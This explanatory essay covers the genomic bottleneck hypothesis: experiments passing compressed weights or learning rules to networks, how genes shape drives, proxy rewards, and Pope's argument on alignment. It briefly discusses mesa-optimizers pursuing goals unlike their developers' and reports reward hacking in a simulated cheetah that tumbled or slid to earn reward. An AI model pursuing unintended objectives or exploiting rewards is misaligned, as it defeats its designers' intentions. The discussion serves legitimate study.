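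Description length also doesn't measure running time. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order. With ten different items, that takes 3.6 million shuffles on average. Many short programs are searches like this one, which generate options, score them and return the best. They are short because a few lines of search can replace a long list of instructions for each case.

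Vendrov argues that evolution and gradient descent therefore favor different kinds of solution. The genomic bottleneck favors short descriptions, and so favors brains that search. Gradient descent adjusts a network whose size and amount of computation are fixed. A search inside the network would take steps and memory away from computing a better direct response, and a shorter description would bring little or no benefit. Vendrov expects the network to learn something more like a collection of rules of thumb, except on tasks such as random mazes, where there are few shortcuts.

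This matters for AI safety because an influential paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, argued that training favors compact solutions and could therefore produce a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. That objective might differ from the one its developers intended. Humans are the standard example, since evolution produced them but they pursue their own goals. If Vendrov is right, the missing bottleneck makes this outcome less likely in AI than the human case suggests.

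Wentworth replied that efficient search rarely means trying one option after another. People solve hard problems mostly by breaking them into parts and drawing analogies, and these methods work on many kinds of problem with modest effort. Vendrov answered that a person who considers a few dozen possibilities is hardly searching at all, so part of the disagreement was about what "search" means. Another commenter thought Vendrov overestimated the bottleneck, because search is so useful for something like inventing a steam engine that people would probably have come to rely on it even with a larger genome.

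The assumption of a fixed computing budget has also become weaker since 2022. It still holds for a single pass through a network, which produces one token. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens on one problem, with a pass for each. It can try an approach, check the result and start again, so it can search over many passes even if no single pass contains a search.

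## Experiments that add a bottleneck to artificial networks

Several groups have built bottlenecks into artificial networks to test whether they help in unfamiliar situations. In most of these experiments, a network inherits a compressed description of a good solution and then faces a task. If it outperforms a network that starts from random weights, that shows only that inheriting something helps. According to the compression argument, it should also outperform a network that inherits a full copy of the weights when the task is new.

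### How a small network generates a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues call the network that performs the task the p-network, after "phenotype", the biologist's word for the organism that a genome produces. A much smaller g-network, or genomic network, generates the p-network's weights. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it once for every pair of neurons produces all the weights.

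The first task was reading handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images. The p-network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), 800 hidden units and 10 outputs, and every unit has a ten-bit label. Five bits of a pixel's label give its column and the other five give its row. For example, the pixel in column 12 and row 7 is labeled 0101000100, and hidden unit 300 is labeled 0100101100. The g-network takes the labels of two units, 20 bits in total, and returns the weight between them. The bits represent the molecular tags on cell surfaces.

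The first layer has 784 × 800 = 627,200 weights, and the g-network that generates them has only 951 adjustable numbers. It cannot store each weight separately, so it learns a formula that roughly reproduces them. The pixel labels make this easier because they use Gray code, a way of writing binary numbers in which consecutive numbers differ in a single digit. Neighboring pixels therefore have similar labels and tend to get similar weights. By choosing this code, the researchers built a little knowledge about images into the experiment.

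Counting the other layer and a few extras, the "genome" has 1,973 numbers and the p-network 636,010, a compression of 322-fold. Training alternates between the two:

1. Gradient descent trains the p-network on 10,000 images.
2. Gradient descent trains the g-networks to reproduce the p-network's new weights, using a sample of about a sixth of them.
3. The g-networks' output replaces the p-network's weights, and the next round begins.

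After 500 rounds, Shuvaev and colleagues test the p-network as the g-networks generate it, with no further training. For deeper networks, random g-networks produce p-networks that cannot learn, so the researchers introduce the generated weights gradually. In round n, the p-network keeps a share e^(−n/20) of its own trained weights and takes the rest from the g-networks. By round 100, its own share is below 1 percent.

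Step 2 writes what the p-network learned back into the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues call this Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic, though they expect the net effect to resemble ordinary evolution. They also use gradient descent for both loops, purely for speed. The method removes the limit on writing learned information into the genome but keeps a limit on how much the genome can store. It is a poor model of evolution, but it suits the compression argument, which concerns only the length of the code.

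### Ability before any training

Shuvaev and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten categories such as airplanes, cars and cats. Random guessing gets 10 percent right on either task.

| Task | Numbers in the p-network | Compression | Correct before training | Ordinary network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
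| MNIST digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Even 613 numbers were enough to generate a network that read digits correctly about four times in five. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights, which preserved their range of sizes but destroyed the wiring, accuracy fell to chance. The shuffled network still learned markedly faster than an ordinary one, so a suitable mix of weight sizes speeds learning even without the wiring, which is needed only for accuracy before training.

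The p-network for photographs compressed less well. It is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters across an image. That design is already a kind of wiring rule, and it probably leaves the g-networks less repetition to compress.

Producing the inherited ability took a lot of training. Each of the 500 rounds on CIFAR-10 included ten passes through the training photographs, or 5,000 passes in all. Evolution spreads this kind of work over many generations, and every newborn benefits. A developer gains nothing from inherited ability on the original task, because copying the finished weights gives 89 percent accuracy immediately.

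Compression also did not make the networks better learners. When Shuvaev and colleagues shifted each compressed network's learning curve so that its starting point lay on the ordinary network's curve, the two curves coincided from there on. The g-network let a network start at 76 percent accuracy, but it then improved just as an ordinary network does after reaching 76 percent.

### Transfer to a new task

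The best test of the compression argument is a task that the genome was not trained on. Shuvaev and colleagues first retrained the digit network on Fashion-MNIST, which has images of clothing in the same format as the digits. It learned slightly more slowly than a network that started from random weights. They suspect that the genome had stored facts about digits because digits are too simple to require general knowledge of images.

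The photographs gave a better result. The new task was SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. An ordinary network needed about 20 passes through the data to learn it, while a network that started with a full copy of the CIFAR-10 weights needed only one. Weights regenerated from the g-networks did equally well, although the g-networks hold only around a hundredth as many numbers. Compression kept what was useful for house numbers but did not improve on the full copy.

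Using a g-network improved on direct copying when only the lowest layers were inherited. With the first layer inherited and the rest random, the network reached 50 percent accuracy after about 3.2 passes if the layer came from a g-network and 4.8 if it was a direct copy. The advantage was similar when the first two layers were inherited. Passing on only the last two layers made learning slower than a random start. The lowest layers respond to simple features such as edges, which occur in nearly every photograph, whereas the last layers are tied to the ten original categories.

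The compressed layers did better on new material than the exact ones, which supports the compression argument. But the advantage is narrow, because it appeared only when part of the network was passed on, and passing on the whole network made learning even faster.

### Video games and a simulated cheetah

In reinforcement learning, a network generated at 492-fold compression played the Atari game BeamRider almost as well as a fully trained one. Performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression, at which fewer than 1,000 numbers replaced 3.3 million. Results were similar for Space Invaders. However, training had only doubled the score of an untrained BeamRider network, so there may not have been much skill to encode.

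The HalfCheetah experiment has the most bearing on AI safety. A two-legged figure in a physics simulator earns reward for moving forward quickly and loses some for using force. Ordinary training usually produced an agent that tumbled along on its head or flipped over and slid on its back. These gaits often received about as much reward as running, and Shuvaev and colleagues class them as reward hacking, meaning that the agent collects a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Agents generated by a g-network at 4.9-fold compression ran conventionally from the first episode.

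The researchers then raised gravity by 50 percent. The compressed agents did badly at first but improved within several hundred episodes. Agents that started from a full copy of ordinary trained weights learned much more slowly, apparently because they first had to unlearn sliding and tumbling, which worked poorly in the higher gravity. On this changed task, inheriting compressed weights therefore worked better than inheriting a full copy, as the compression argument predicts.

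The p-network has only 6,092 numbers, so 4.9-fold compression leaves about 1,240, which is very mild compression compared with the other experiments. The learning curves average four runs. If ordinary training gave a normal gait one time in three, all four runs would do so by chance about once in 81 tries, so luck alone is a poor explanation. But four runs are too few to establish how often a compressed agent would still exploit the reward.

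It is also unclear whether the length of the genome was responsible. The training method repeatedly replaces the p-network's weights with a rough approximation, which might eliminate gaits that depend on precise weights, regardless of the genome's length. Training an uncompressed network with similar disturbances would help separate the two explanations.

The g-network was biased toward gaits that were easy for it to encode, and in this simulator the easy gait happened to be the one the designers intended. Nothing in the g-network represented that intention. Where the simplest way to earn a reward is to exploit it, the same bias could make exploitation more likely.

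### Random wiring and repeated modules

Lachi and colleagues tried their model of randomly wired cell types on a version of the same cheetah. Even with as many types as units, and therefore no compression, their agents earned only about 45 percent of the ordinary agent's return. On a four-legged "ant" they earned about 75 percent. Performance fell quickly at around 16 types. On the two image tasks, this method did better than the g-network at high compression and worse at low compression, because its training penalty keeps the randomness above zero.

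The randomness could also help a species survive change, because a few members may happen to suit the new conditions even if the typical member generalizes badly. Lachi and colleagues drew 100 networks from one genome evolved for the ant and tested them, without training, on ants with normal and longer legs. The networks differed a great deal, and some handled the long legs far better than average. Those that did well on one body tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.64). With a four-legged robot, a network's performance on rough ground was nearly unrelated to its performance on stairs.

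*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 survey of how neuroscience might help make AI safe, is more positive about both methods and describes their compression as a regularizer that lets networks generalize effectively. This description fits the g-network's results for the lower image layers and the cheetah, but not for the clothing. Lachi and colleagues mostly measured ability at birth on the task for which they had optimized the genome.

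Hamidi and colleagues applied a g-network to memory in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. Their network receives a stream of zeros and ones. In the harder of two tasks, it has to report whether the last n digits contain an odd number of ones, for every n from 2 up to some N. The network begins with one module of 20 to 80 neurons that solves n = 2. Whenever it passes 98 percent accuracy, it gains an identical copy of the module to handle the next n. Only the connections from each module to the next and the simple readout that gives the answer have to be worked out anew.

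Training those connections directly requires one number per connection. With 80 neurons per module and N = 40, there are 38 links between modules with 80² = 6,400 connections each, or about 243,000 numbers. A g-network instead takes the two neurons' positions and the module's number and outputs the weight. It solved equally hard versions of the task with orders of magnitude fewer trained numbers, and its size hardly grew with N. Hamidi and colleagues used the error on the task to train the g-network directly, so they did not need a separate step of imitating trained weights.

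The g-network achieved this by reusing nearly the same wiring between modules. The weights between one pair of modules correlated with those between another pair at 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 under direct training. Repeated wiring suits parity especially well, because every step performs the same operation of combining the running answer with one more digit.

The compressed networks also tolerated random changes to their weights better than directly trained networks, though mainly when modules had fewer than 60 neurons; in larger modules, directly trained networks did about as well. Hamidi and colleagues added noise of the same absolute size to both kinds of network, so some of the difference may reflect the different sizes of their weights. Tolerating damaged wiring is useful, but it is not the same as handling a new task. Some g-networks also took a long time to start learning,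 depending on their random starting numbers.

### Inheriting rules for learning

A genome could also specify how connections change with experience and leave their strengths to be learned. Experiments of this kind use Hebbian rules, which adjust a connection according to the activity x of the sending neuron and y of the receiving one:

Δw = η · (A·x·y + B·x + C·y + D)

An outer loop uses evolutionary search to choose the five numbers η, A, B, C and D. Each "life" then starts from random weights, which the rules have to turn into a working network while the agent is acting. What an agent learned is lost at the end of its life, as a rat's maps are. Both the evolutionary search and the loss of what was learned make these experiments closer to biology than the g-network is.

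If every connection has its own rule, the genome is five times as large as the network. Palm and colleagues tried to make connections share a limited set of rules, searching at the same time for the rules and for which connections should use each one. On a four-legged walking task, agents with a rule per connection covered an average distance of 928 on the standard body, while agents with shared rules scored between −1 and 3. A different optimizer raised one shared-rule version to only 555. Sharing rules also failed on a car-racing task.

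Palm and colleagues concluded that their results did not support the hypothesis, but they attributed this to the difficulty of the search. It is hard to improve a rule before any connections use it, and hard to assign connections to rules that don't yet do anything useful. Their set-up was also an unusual bottleneck, because storing the probability that each connection uses each rule took more numbers than the original rules had.

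In *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, Pedersen and Risi (2021) first evolved a separate Hebbian learning rule for each of a network's 12,288 connections. They then repeatedly merged similar rules and evolved the merged set further until 384 rules were left, which reduced the number of evolved parameters from 61,440 to 1,920. They evolved the agents on one robot body and tested them on 30 altered ones, where agents with fewer rules were more robust.

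Two of their other comparisons weaken the case for the bottleneck. Networks with fixed weights did about as well if they had trained with noisy inputs, so a much simpler regularizer gave a similar benefit. And agents that began with only 500 rules did worse than agents whose rules had merged down from thousands, so a small number of rules was not enough by itself. The count of 1,920 also leaves out the list that says which rule each connection uses. Picking one of 384 rules takes about 8.6 bits, so the list needs

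12,288 × 8.6 bits ≈ 106,000 bits ≈ 13 kilobytes,

while the rules themselves take up about 8 kilobytes at 32 bits per number. Most of this genome is still a lookup table.

*Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2021) replaces the table of numbers for individual connections with numbers attached to neurons. Each number in a connection's plasticity rule is the product of one number from the sending neuron and one from the receiving neuron. A layer that joins n neurons to n others then needs 8n numbers instead of 4n². With 64 neurons on each side, that is 512 instead of 16,384.

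Their agents had to find a goal in random mazes, seeing only the nine squares around them, and had eight attempts at each maze. The mazes were new to every agent, so the experiment measured how well the agents learned. The comparison included an LSTM, an older type of network that remembers by updating an internal state while its weights stay fixed. The LSTM did slightly better in the smallest mazes, which were 9 squares across. The agents with decomposed rules did better in mazes 15 and 21 squares across, although they inherited about 1,300 numbers and the LSTM had more than 20,000. The LSTM started well but stopped improving after about the third attempt, while the other agents started badly and kept improving, up to the last attempt in the largest mazes.

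These agents differ in more than genome size. Over a lifetime the decomposed rules can alter 5,120 numbers, mostly connection weights, while an LSTM of the same width can alter only the 128 numbers in its internal state. Wang and colleagues think this larger capacity for change matters too. Their comparison with a network of the same size that had separate rules for each connection is a fairer test of the bottleneck. That network could in principle do anything the decomposed version could, but it did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that having more inherited numbers may lead to overfitting on the training mazes, which is consistent with the compression argument, or may simply make the evolutionary search harder. They ran the search only twice per method, so the ranking of close competitors is uncertain.

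A version with an even smaller genome, of 707 inherited numbers, performed significantly worse, although its network was also smaller. These results support the relearning argument at least as much as the compression argument, because the successful agents inherited little knowledge of mazes but a good way to learn about them.

### A language model that inherits its wiring

All of these networks are tiny by current standards. The closest test on language models is *Model Connectomes*, a preliminary study by Kotar and Tuckute (2025). They used a network with the same design and size as the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which has 124 million weights. They trained an "ancestor" on text from a set of 4 billion tokens, then set the weakest 20 percent of its weights to zero and reset each remaining weight to +0.02 or −0.02, according to its sign. The next generation started training from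 those weights, and after six generations about a quarter of the connections were left.

A new model inherited this pattern of zeros, pluses and minuses, which Kotar and Tuckute call a connectome. It then trained on 100 million tokens of different text, roughly the amount of language a child encounters by the age of 10. It predicted new text better than a standard model with all its connections and random starting weights, and did better on two common benchmarks, one about everyday situations and one about general knowledge. A model with an equally sparse but random pattern did worst, so the particular pattern mattered. Four repetitions of each model gave consistent results.

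The networks that inherited their initial weights from Shuvaev and colleagues' g-network performed well before training but learned no faster afterward. The language models' inheritance instead helped them learn faster but did not make them perform well at the start.

Kotar and Tuckute also pruned a 417-million-weight network to 109 million connections. After training on the small dataset, the pruned network predicted text about as well as the 124-million-weight model did after training on the large one. The final generation needed much less training data, but its ancestors had trained on the large dataset, and part of what they learned reached it through the connectome.

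Neither control inherited anything, so the experiment mainly shows that an inheritance can remain useful after heavy compression. Kotar and Tuckute also plotted the score of an ordinary 124-million-weight model trained on the large dataset, which serves as a rough stand-in for full inheritance. A descendant that copied all of that model's weights would start with its score, and the connectome model of the same size never quite reached it. The bottleneck therefore reduced performance on familiar text. These measurements don't show whether it would help on unfamiliar tasks, as it did for the cheetah.

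The connectome is also a fairly wide channel. If a quarter of the positions are nonzero, with pluses and minuses equally common, each position carries about 1.06 bits:

124 million × 1.06 bits ≈ 131 million bits ≈ 16 megabytes.

At 3.6 bits per weight, the estimate from the memorization experiments, the full network could hold about 56 megabytes, only three or four times as much. The plausible range for the part of the human genome that concerns the brain includes 16 megabytes, and that part has to provide for a hundred trillion synapses. Pruning alone could not make the description that small, since even a sparse list of so many connections is far too long for a genome. The most direct test of the compression argument would be to measure how performance on various tasks changes with the amount of information the connectome passes on, which Kotar and Tuckute leave to future work.

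## Evolved drives and what the genome can specify

The bottlenecks in these experiments passed on skills and wiring. Animals also inherit drives, which have to work with whatever the individual learns. A person may want status or fear death, but nobody is born with either concept. If people inherit such drives, their genes have to shape a reaction to a concept that the brain forms only years after birth.

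### Learned concepts have no fixed address

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes cannot do this directly. Turner compares the problem to that of engineers who want an AI to value trees. The trained network may well contain a concept of a tree, but nobody can tell before training which of its units will represent it. So nobody can write code in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. The argument about the genome is similar:

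1. People learn concepts such as death and status from experience.
2. Which neurons come to represent a concept depends on that experience.
3. Genes can wire a ready-made circuit only to neurons that development puts in a predictable place.
4. Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that responds whenever a person thinks about death.

Turner applies the same reasoning to noticing that someone has higher status, thinking about cheating on a partner, and telling fiction from reality. Genes still influence all of these, but only indirectly.

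The second step is the easiest to challenge. Brains might learn concepts in such a regular order that the concept of a person always ends up in about the same place relative to the areas that handle edges and shapes. A circuit wired to that place would then work. Turner replies that brain areas take on very different functions in people blind from birth. Their circuit would connect to the wrong neurons, and they would lack any concern for others that depended on it. Turner thinks it more likely that no such circuit exists. Turner's estimate of the chance that genes reach such concepts in some other way began below 4 percent, rose to 8 percent after a conversation with Ngo, and later fell to 3 percent.

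A larger genome would not remove this obstacle, because the difficulty is in identifying the right neurons rather than in storing enough information. Even a genome as long as a lungfish's could not list the neurons for a given role when they have yet to take it on.

### How inherited circuits attach to learned concepts

Some neurons do have predictable locations. Turner points out that genes could connect a detector for cute faces to the cells that carry signals from the eye, and let the detector trigger reward. Asterisk's essay on Byrnes's theory describes a brain region suited to this, the superior colliculus. It is a mostly innate visual system, separate from the visual cortex, that quickly detects motion, faces and threats.

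The body supplies other signals. In a reply to Turner, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that organisms found food and avoided danger long before any had a cortex. Evolution could connect the new learning machinery to these old control circuits instead of evolving new ones. When a person sees a lion, the old circuits change the state of the body, and the cortex learns to predict that change along with its other inputs. The learned idea of a lion then evokes fear, even though genes didn't have to specify where in the brain that idea would be. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that this mechanism gives genes meaningful access to abstract concepts.

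Byrnes has proposed a more detailed mechanism. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes small learned predictors that link the inherited steering subsystem to the learning subsystem it trains. Fear of spiders would develop as follows:

1. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to something small that skitters, and triggers a jittery feeling.
2. The same detector pulls attention to the spider, so that the cortex represents the spider and not whatever the person was daydreaming about.
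3. A predictor with inputs from many cortical neurons adjusts its connections until the active ones predict the jitters.
4. Later, the word "spider" activates some of the same neurons, and the predictor sets off the jitters by itself.

In the simplest predictor of this kind, the output is ŷ = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the activity of cortical neuron i. If the strength of the actual reaction is y, each connection changes by

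Δwᵢ = η · (y − ŷ) · xᵢ

Only neurons that are active at the time change their influence, and the changes stop once the prediction is right. The genes have to specify the detector, the reaction and where the predictor sends its output, but not which neurons represent spiders, because the predictor learns this. Turner's conclusion therefore holds for ready-made circuits but not for learned connections.

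The detector itself stays crude, so a centipede will set it off and a motionless venomous spider may not. In imprinting, goslings follow whatever suitable object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is nearly always their mother but can be a boot or a box. In *Symbol Grounding and Human Social Instincts*, Byrnes suggests that a crude detector trains a predictor during those hours and that the predictor then stops learning. The detector only has to pick out the right target during a short period when few other large things are moving nearby.

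In reply to a similar proposal, Turner argued that imprinting depends on things an animal can see, so it doesn't show that genes can specify abstract concepts. A chain of simple cues might let genes specify more. Asterisk describes a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with an innate cue for one object making another move and uses it to learn what hands look like. With an innate face detector, the model then learns to judge where people are looking, on the assumption that eyes tend to follow hands. Nobody has traced a comparable chain to the concepts of status or being cheated, and Turner could not think of a plausible starting cue for being cheated.

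There is some biological support for many separate predictors. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning center in the fly's brain. But Asterisk's essay says the details of the theory are far from validated. Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, but much less confident about how particular social instincts use them.

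### The case for more specific inheritance

Yudkowsky thinks that people inherit much more specific material. In his conversation with Alexander, he describes a "prespecified parts list" from which experience assembles an adult's morality. A mind without those parts would not develop the same morality from the same childhood. He cites the Soviet project of raising a "New Soviet Human", which in his view failed because the upbringing required parts that people don't have. That failure is a reason to doubt that people are endlessly malleable, but it is little evidence of how specific the parts are.

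He also cites the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people see four cards and decide which to turn over to check a rule, such as "if one side shows an even number, the other side is red". They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18, although the logic is identical. The conventional explanation, according to Yudkowsky, is an innate cheater detector. But people know the drinking rule before they see the cards, so ordinary learning could also explain the difference. Language models have no inherited cheater detector, yet a problem's content affects their performance in similar ways.

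Even basic perception can be less innate than it looks. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the arrowheads on two equal lines make one line look longer. One commenter on Turner's essay quoted a study of 16 societies in which American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari were unaffected by the illusion.

Behavior genetics offers a different kind of evidence. In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller uses it to criticize shard theory, the account of human values that Turner and Pope developed. Heritability, h², is the share of the differences among people in a population that is due to genetic differences. A common estimate compares the correlation between identical twins, who share essentially all their DNA, with the correlation between fraternal twins, who share half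 of the DNA that varies:

h² ≈ 2 · (r_identical − r_fraternal)

Miller argues that many human values are heritable, and that the heritability of behavioral traits tends to rise as people grow up. Neither should be true if people learned their values entirely from their surroundings. Researchers can estimate heritability by doubling the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins, so correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 on a political questionnaire would give an estimate of 0.4.

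However, heritability measures differences between people, not how a trait develops. Genes build human legs, but the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero because most of the variation comes from accidents. A value can also be heritable without any gene specific to it. For example, a gene that makes disapproval slightly more painful could make its carriers more conventional in any society, and so affect their politics differently in each one. The rise in heritability with age also fits this explanation, since adults have more freedom than children to settle into whatever their own reward circuits reinforce.

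One reply to Miller estimates that describing the inherited reward circuits would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. Thousands of lines would fit easily in Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes, but a billion would need more than a hundred times the capacity of the whole genome.

Researchers can also look for the genes involved. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of many DNA variants on a trait. *Challenging the utility of polygenic scores for social science* argues that these scores obscure cultural influences and structural disadvantages. For example, if a society kept red-haired children out of school, variants for red hair would predict low education without affecting the ability to learn. Twin estimates have a different weakness, because they assume that identical twins aren't treated more alike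 than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

The genetic evidence rules out a blank slate, a view Turner does not defend. It can't show whether people inherit values themselves or settings of the circuits that help them learn values.

### Empathy as an inexpensive addition

Yudkowsky's account of empathy falls between these views, because it starts from a specific inherited feature but needs very little new machinery. Our ancestors already predicted other people by running their own brains in a special mode, as if they were the other person. They also gained from doing favors that others would later return, which required knowing what others would like. They could easily find this out by noticing what they felt in the special mode. Evolution then only had to make that feeling matter to them, as it does when an onlooker winces at somebody dropping a rock on their foot.

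Evolution added a few simple circuits to much older machinery. A drive to calculate the expected return on each favor would have required far more, including concepts whose location in the brain the genome cannot specify.

Byrnes proposes a way to build such circuits. A predictor that has learned when to cringe takes input from neurons that represent "my stomach is getting punched". Some of those neurons also help represent "his stomach is getting punched", so watching someone else get punched produces a weaker version of the same reaction. Inherited detectors for faces and voices help distinguish the two cases by signaling that another person is present and briefly turning attention away from the onlooker's own body. The inherited circuits can then treat the weak reaction as information about how the other person feels.

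What happens next depends on a setting that runs from enemy to friend. In rough symbols,

reward = a · f · p

where p is how pleased the other person seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how much seems to be at stake. A friend's pain makes the product negative, so it hurts to watch. An enemy's pain makes it positive, which is schadenfreude. Byrnes thinks that the same circuit also produces the desire for admiration. Eye contact activates it strongly, and people who make eye contact are usually thinking about the person they are looking at. What that person learns to seek is therefore often others' pleasure in him or her.

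If this is right, compassion, spite and the desire for approval share most of their machinery. The evidence is thin, though. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped rats, but only when they felt friendly toward them. He notes that rats may do this for a simpler reason, such as an inborn liking for the sound of happy squeaks.

### Why selection favors proxies for fitness

All of these drives reward something other than reproductive success. One explanation is that genes could not specify reproductive success as a goal. But simulations show that rewards for proxies can outcompete a direct reward for fitness.

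Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished an agent's fitness, F, from the reward r that it learns to pursue. The best reward is the one whose learner achieves the highest average fitness across the environments it may be born into:

r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one agent's life while it learns from r. In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed from one life to the next. Fitness rose by one for every step the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat.

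Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards, each of which gave a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent thus received 0.04 more reward when it wasn't thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-based one penalized thirst. When the penalty was too large, agents drank so often that they ate too little.

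In another experiment, boxes contained food only in the second half of an agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes slightly rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward function practiced on empty boxes for 10,000 steps, so they could get the food as soon as it appeared.

The follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, has the most striking result. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and could see a worm only when standing on it. Whenever it ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. Rewarded only for eating, the bird caught an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. It kept expecting worms where it had found them before, and got stuck. A bird that moved at random caught 60.5. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to novelty, measured as

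1 − 1/c,

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Birds with this reward caught 408.7 worms.

Small genomes did not cause these results. Every search included the fitness-based reward, which was at least as simple as the winning rewards. It lost because the agents had short lives and poor models of the world. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this explanation by varying how far ahead a bird could plan when it could see the worm. With a horizon of eight steps or more, which was enough to reach food from anywhere, no reward did better than the designers' measure of success. At shorter horizons a proxy reward helped, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

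The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, came to a similar conclusion about people. Wanting as many descendants as possible would be the best drive for someone who fully understood how the world works, but it helps everyone else to value intermediate steps such as eating and sex.

These searches examined every reward on a list, whereas natural selection works through births and deaths. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulated a population in which well-fed agents lived longer and had more offspring. Each agent inherited two numbers from its parent, with small random changes, that set its rewards for food and for effort. Both numbers began at random values.

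A positive reward for food evolved reliably. The reward for effort became slightly negative in some cases, like fatigue, which saves energy. In others it became strongly positive and made agents so active that they foraged inefficiently. Rewards for less important foods, either low in energy or poisonous, were also less stable than rewards for normal food. Two numbers could have encoded better drives, so limited storage cannot explain the wasteful ones. Selection seems to have set drives precisely only where errors substantially reduced fitness.

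### Drives in modern conditions

A larger genome could have improved a particular drive only if selection could have favored a better version. Suppose a proxy and the outcome it stands for occurred together in every situation a species' ancestors met. Animals that pursued the proxy would have left as many offspring as animals that pursued the outcome, so selection would not have favored either drive, even with more room in the genome to specify one.

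Sweet taste comes close to this. For most of human history, sweet foods such as ripe fruit and honey supplied useful energy, and few people could get too much of them. Diet soda separates the taste from the energy, and cheap sugar provides far more energy than people need. The new environment is enough to explain both problems, but not why the craving survives once a person knows that sugar is harmful. The reading limit probably matters here, because the inherited circuits respond to taste and have no direct access to what the person has learned about diabetes.

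Contraception similarly separated sex from reproduction. Before it was reliable, a desire for sex and an attachment to babies would usually have produced children, so a separate wish for descendants would have added little. Such a wish is also hard for genes to specify because it involves a concept that people have to learn. Many people do want children, but often not as many as they could raise. Selection has had little time to respond, because the contraceptive pill dates from about 1960, fewer than three generations ago. At 2 bits per generation, selection could have added only about 5 bits of information to the genome in that time.

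Attraction between siblings shows that a drive can misfire without modern technology. People rarely feel attracted to those they grew up with, which normally prevents inbreeding, but the inhibition can fail when siblings grow up apart. It relies on childhood familiarity because inherited circuits have no direct access to kinship. A more elaborate set of cues might have caught these cases, so limits on what the genome can specify could be part of the explanation. But if ancestral siblings were seldom separated, there was little selection pressure for a better cue.

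The small genome more plausibly explains the breadth of human care. A simple circuit that responds to faces, voices and apparent feelings will also respond to a stranger, an injured dog or an actor pretending to die. Restricting it to people who might return a favor would have taken additional circuits, which selection would have had to build and maintain. Turner lists the difference between reality and fiction among the things that genes cannot detect. Some people cry at a death in a film even though they know it isn't real.

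Much still depends on the environment. Byrnes suggests that young children fear unfamiliar adults by default and relax once their predictors learn that a particular adult is safe. He also thinks that people come to treat others as friends partly because good things happen when those others are around. In a peaceful city, where most dealings with strangers go well, the same inherited circuits would lead people to care about far more strangers than in a village that its neighbors often raid. In wartime, those circuits could make people enjoy an enemy's suffering.

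The circuits also don't explain why some people give money to prevent diseases in countries they will never visit, or stop eating meat after reading an argument. Those choices depend partly on reasoning and on what a culture teaches. A small genome may have left care broad enough for arguments and teaching to influence it.

Whether any of this counts as generalizing well depends on the standard. Grieving for a character in a novel is as much a mistake as drinking diet soda if the standard is reproductive success. People approve of broad sympathy because they judge it by values that sympathy helped to form.

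## Values set by gradient descent and how they generalize

A genome cannot connect a drive to a concept that the brain has not learned yet. But by the time developers train a language model to be honest, pretraining has already given it some concept of honesty, and gradient descent can change the weights that hold that concept. Pope thinks this difference is so large that evolution's failure to make people care about genetic fitness is almost no guide to how hard AI alignment will be.

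### The argument from direct control

Pope's case has three premises:

1. Gradient descent can change a model's learned concepts and their influence on its behavior, whereas evolution could change only the brain's learning process and its rewards.
2. Developers can train a model on the situations they care about.
3. Pretraining supplies human concepts of value before anyone tries to instill values.

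If all three hold, a model's values should end up much closer to its developers' intentions than human values are to genetic fitness.

On the first premise, Pope compares evolution to someone who has to land a plane at a particular airport by shaping its fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is. Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favor reward circuits that made them value fitness. But a language model can explain human welfare in detail.

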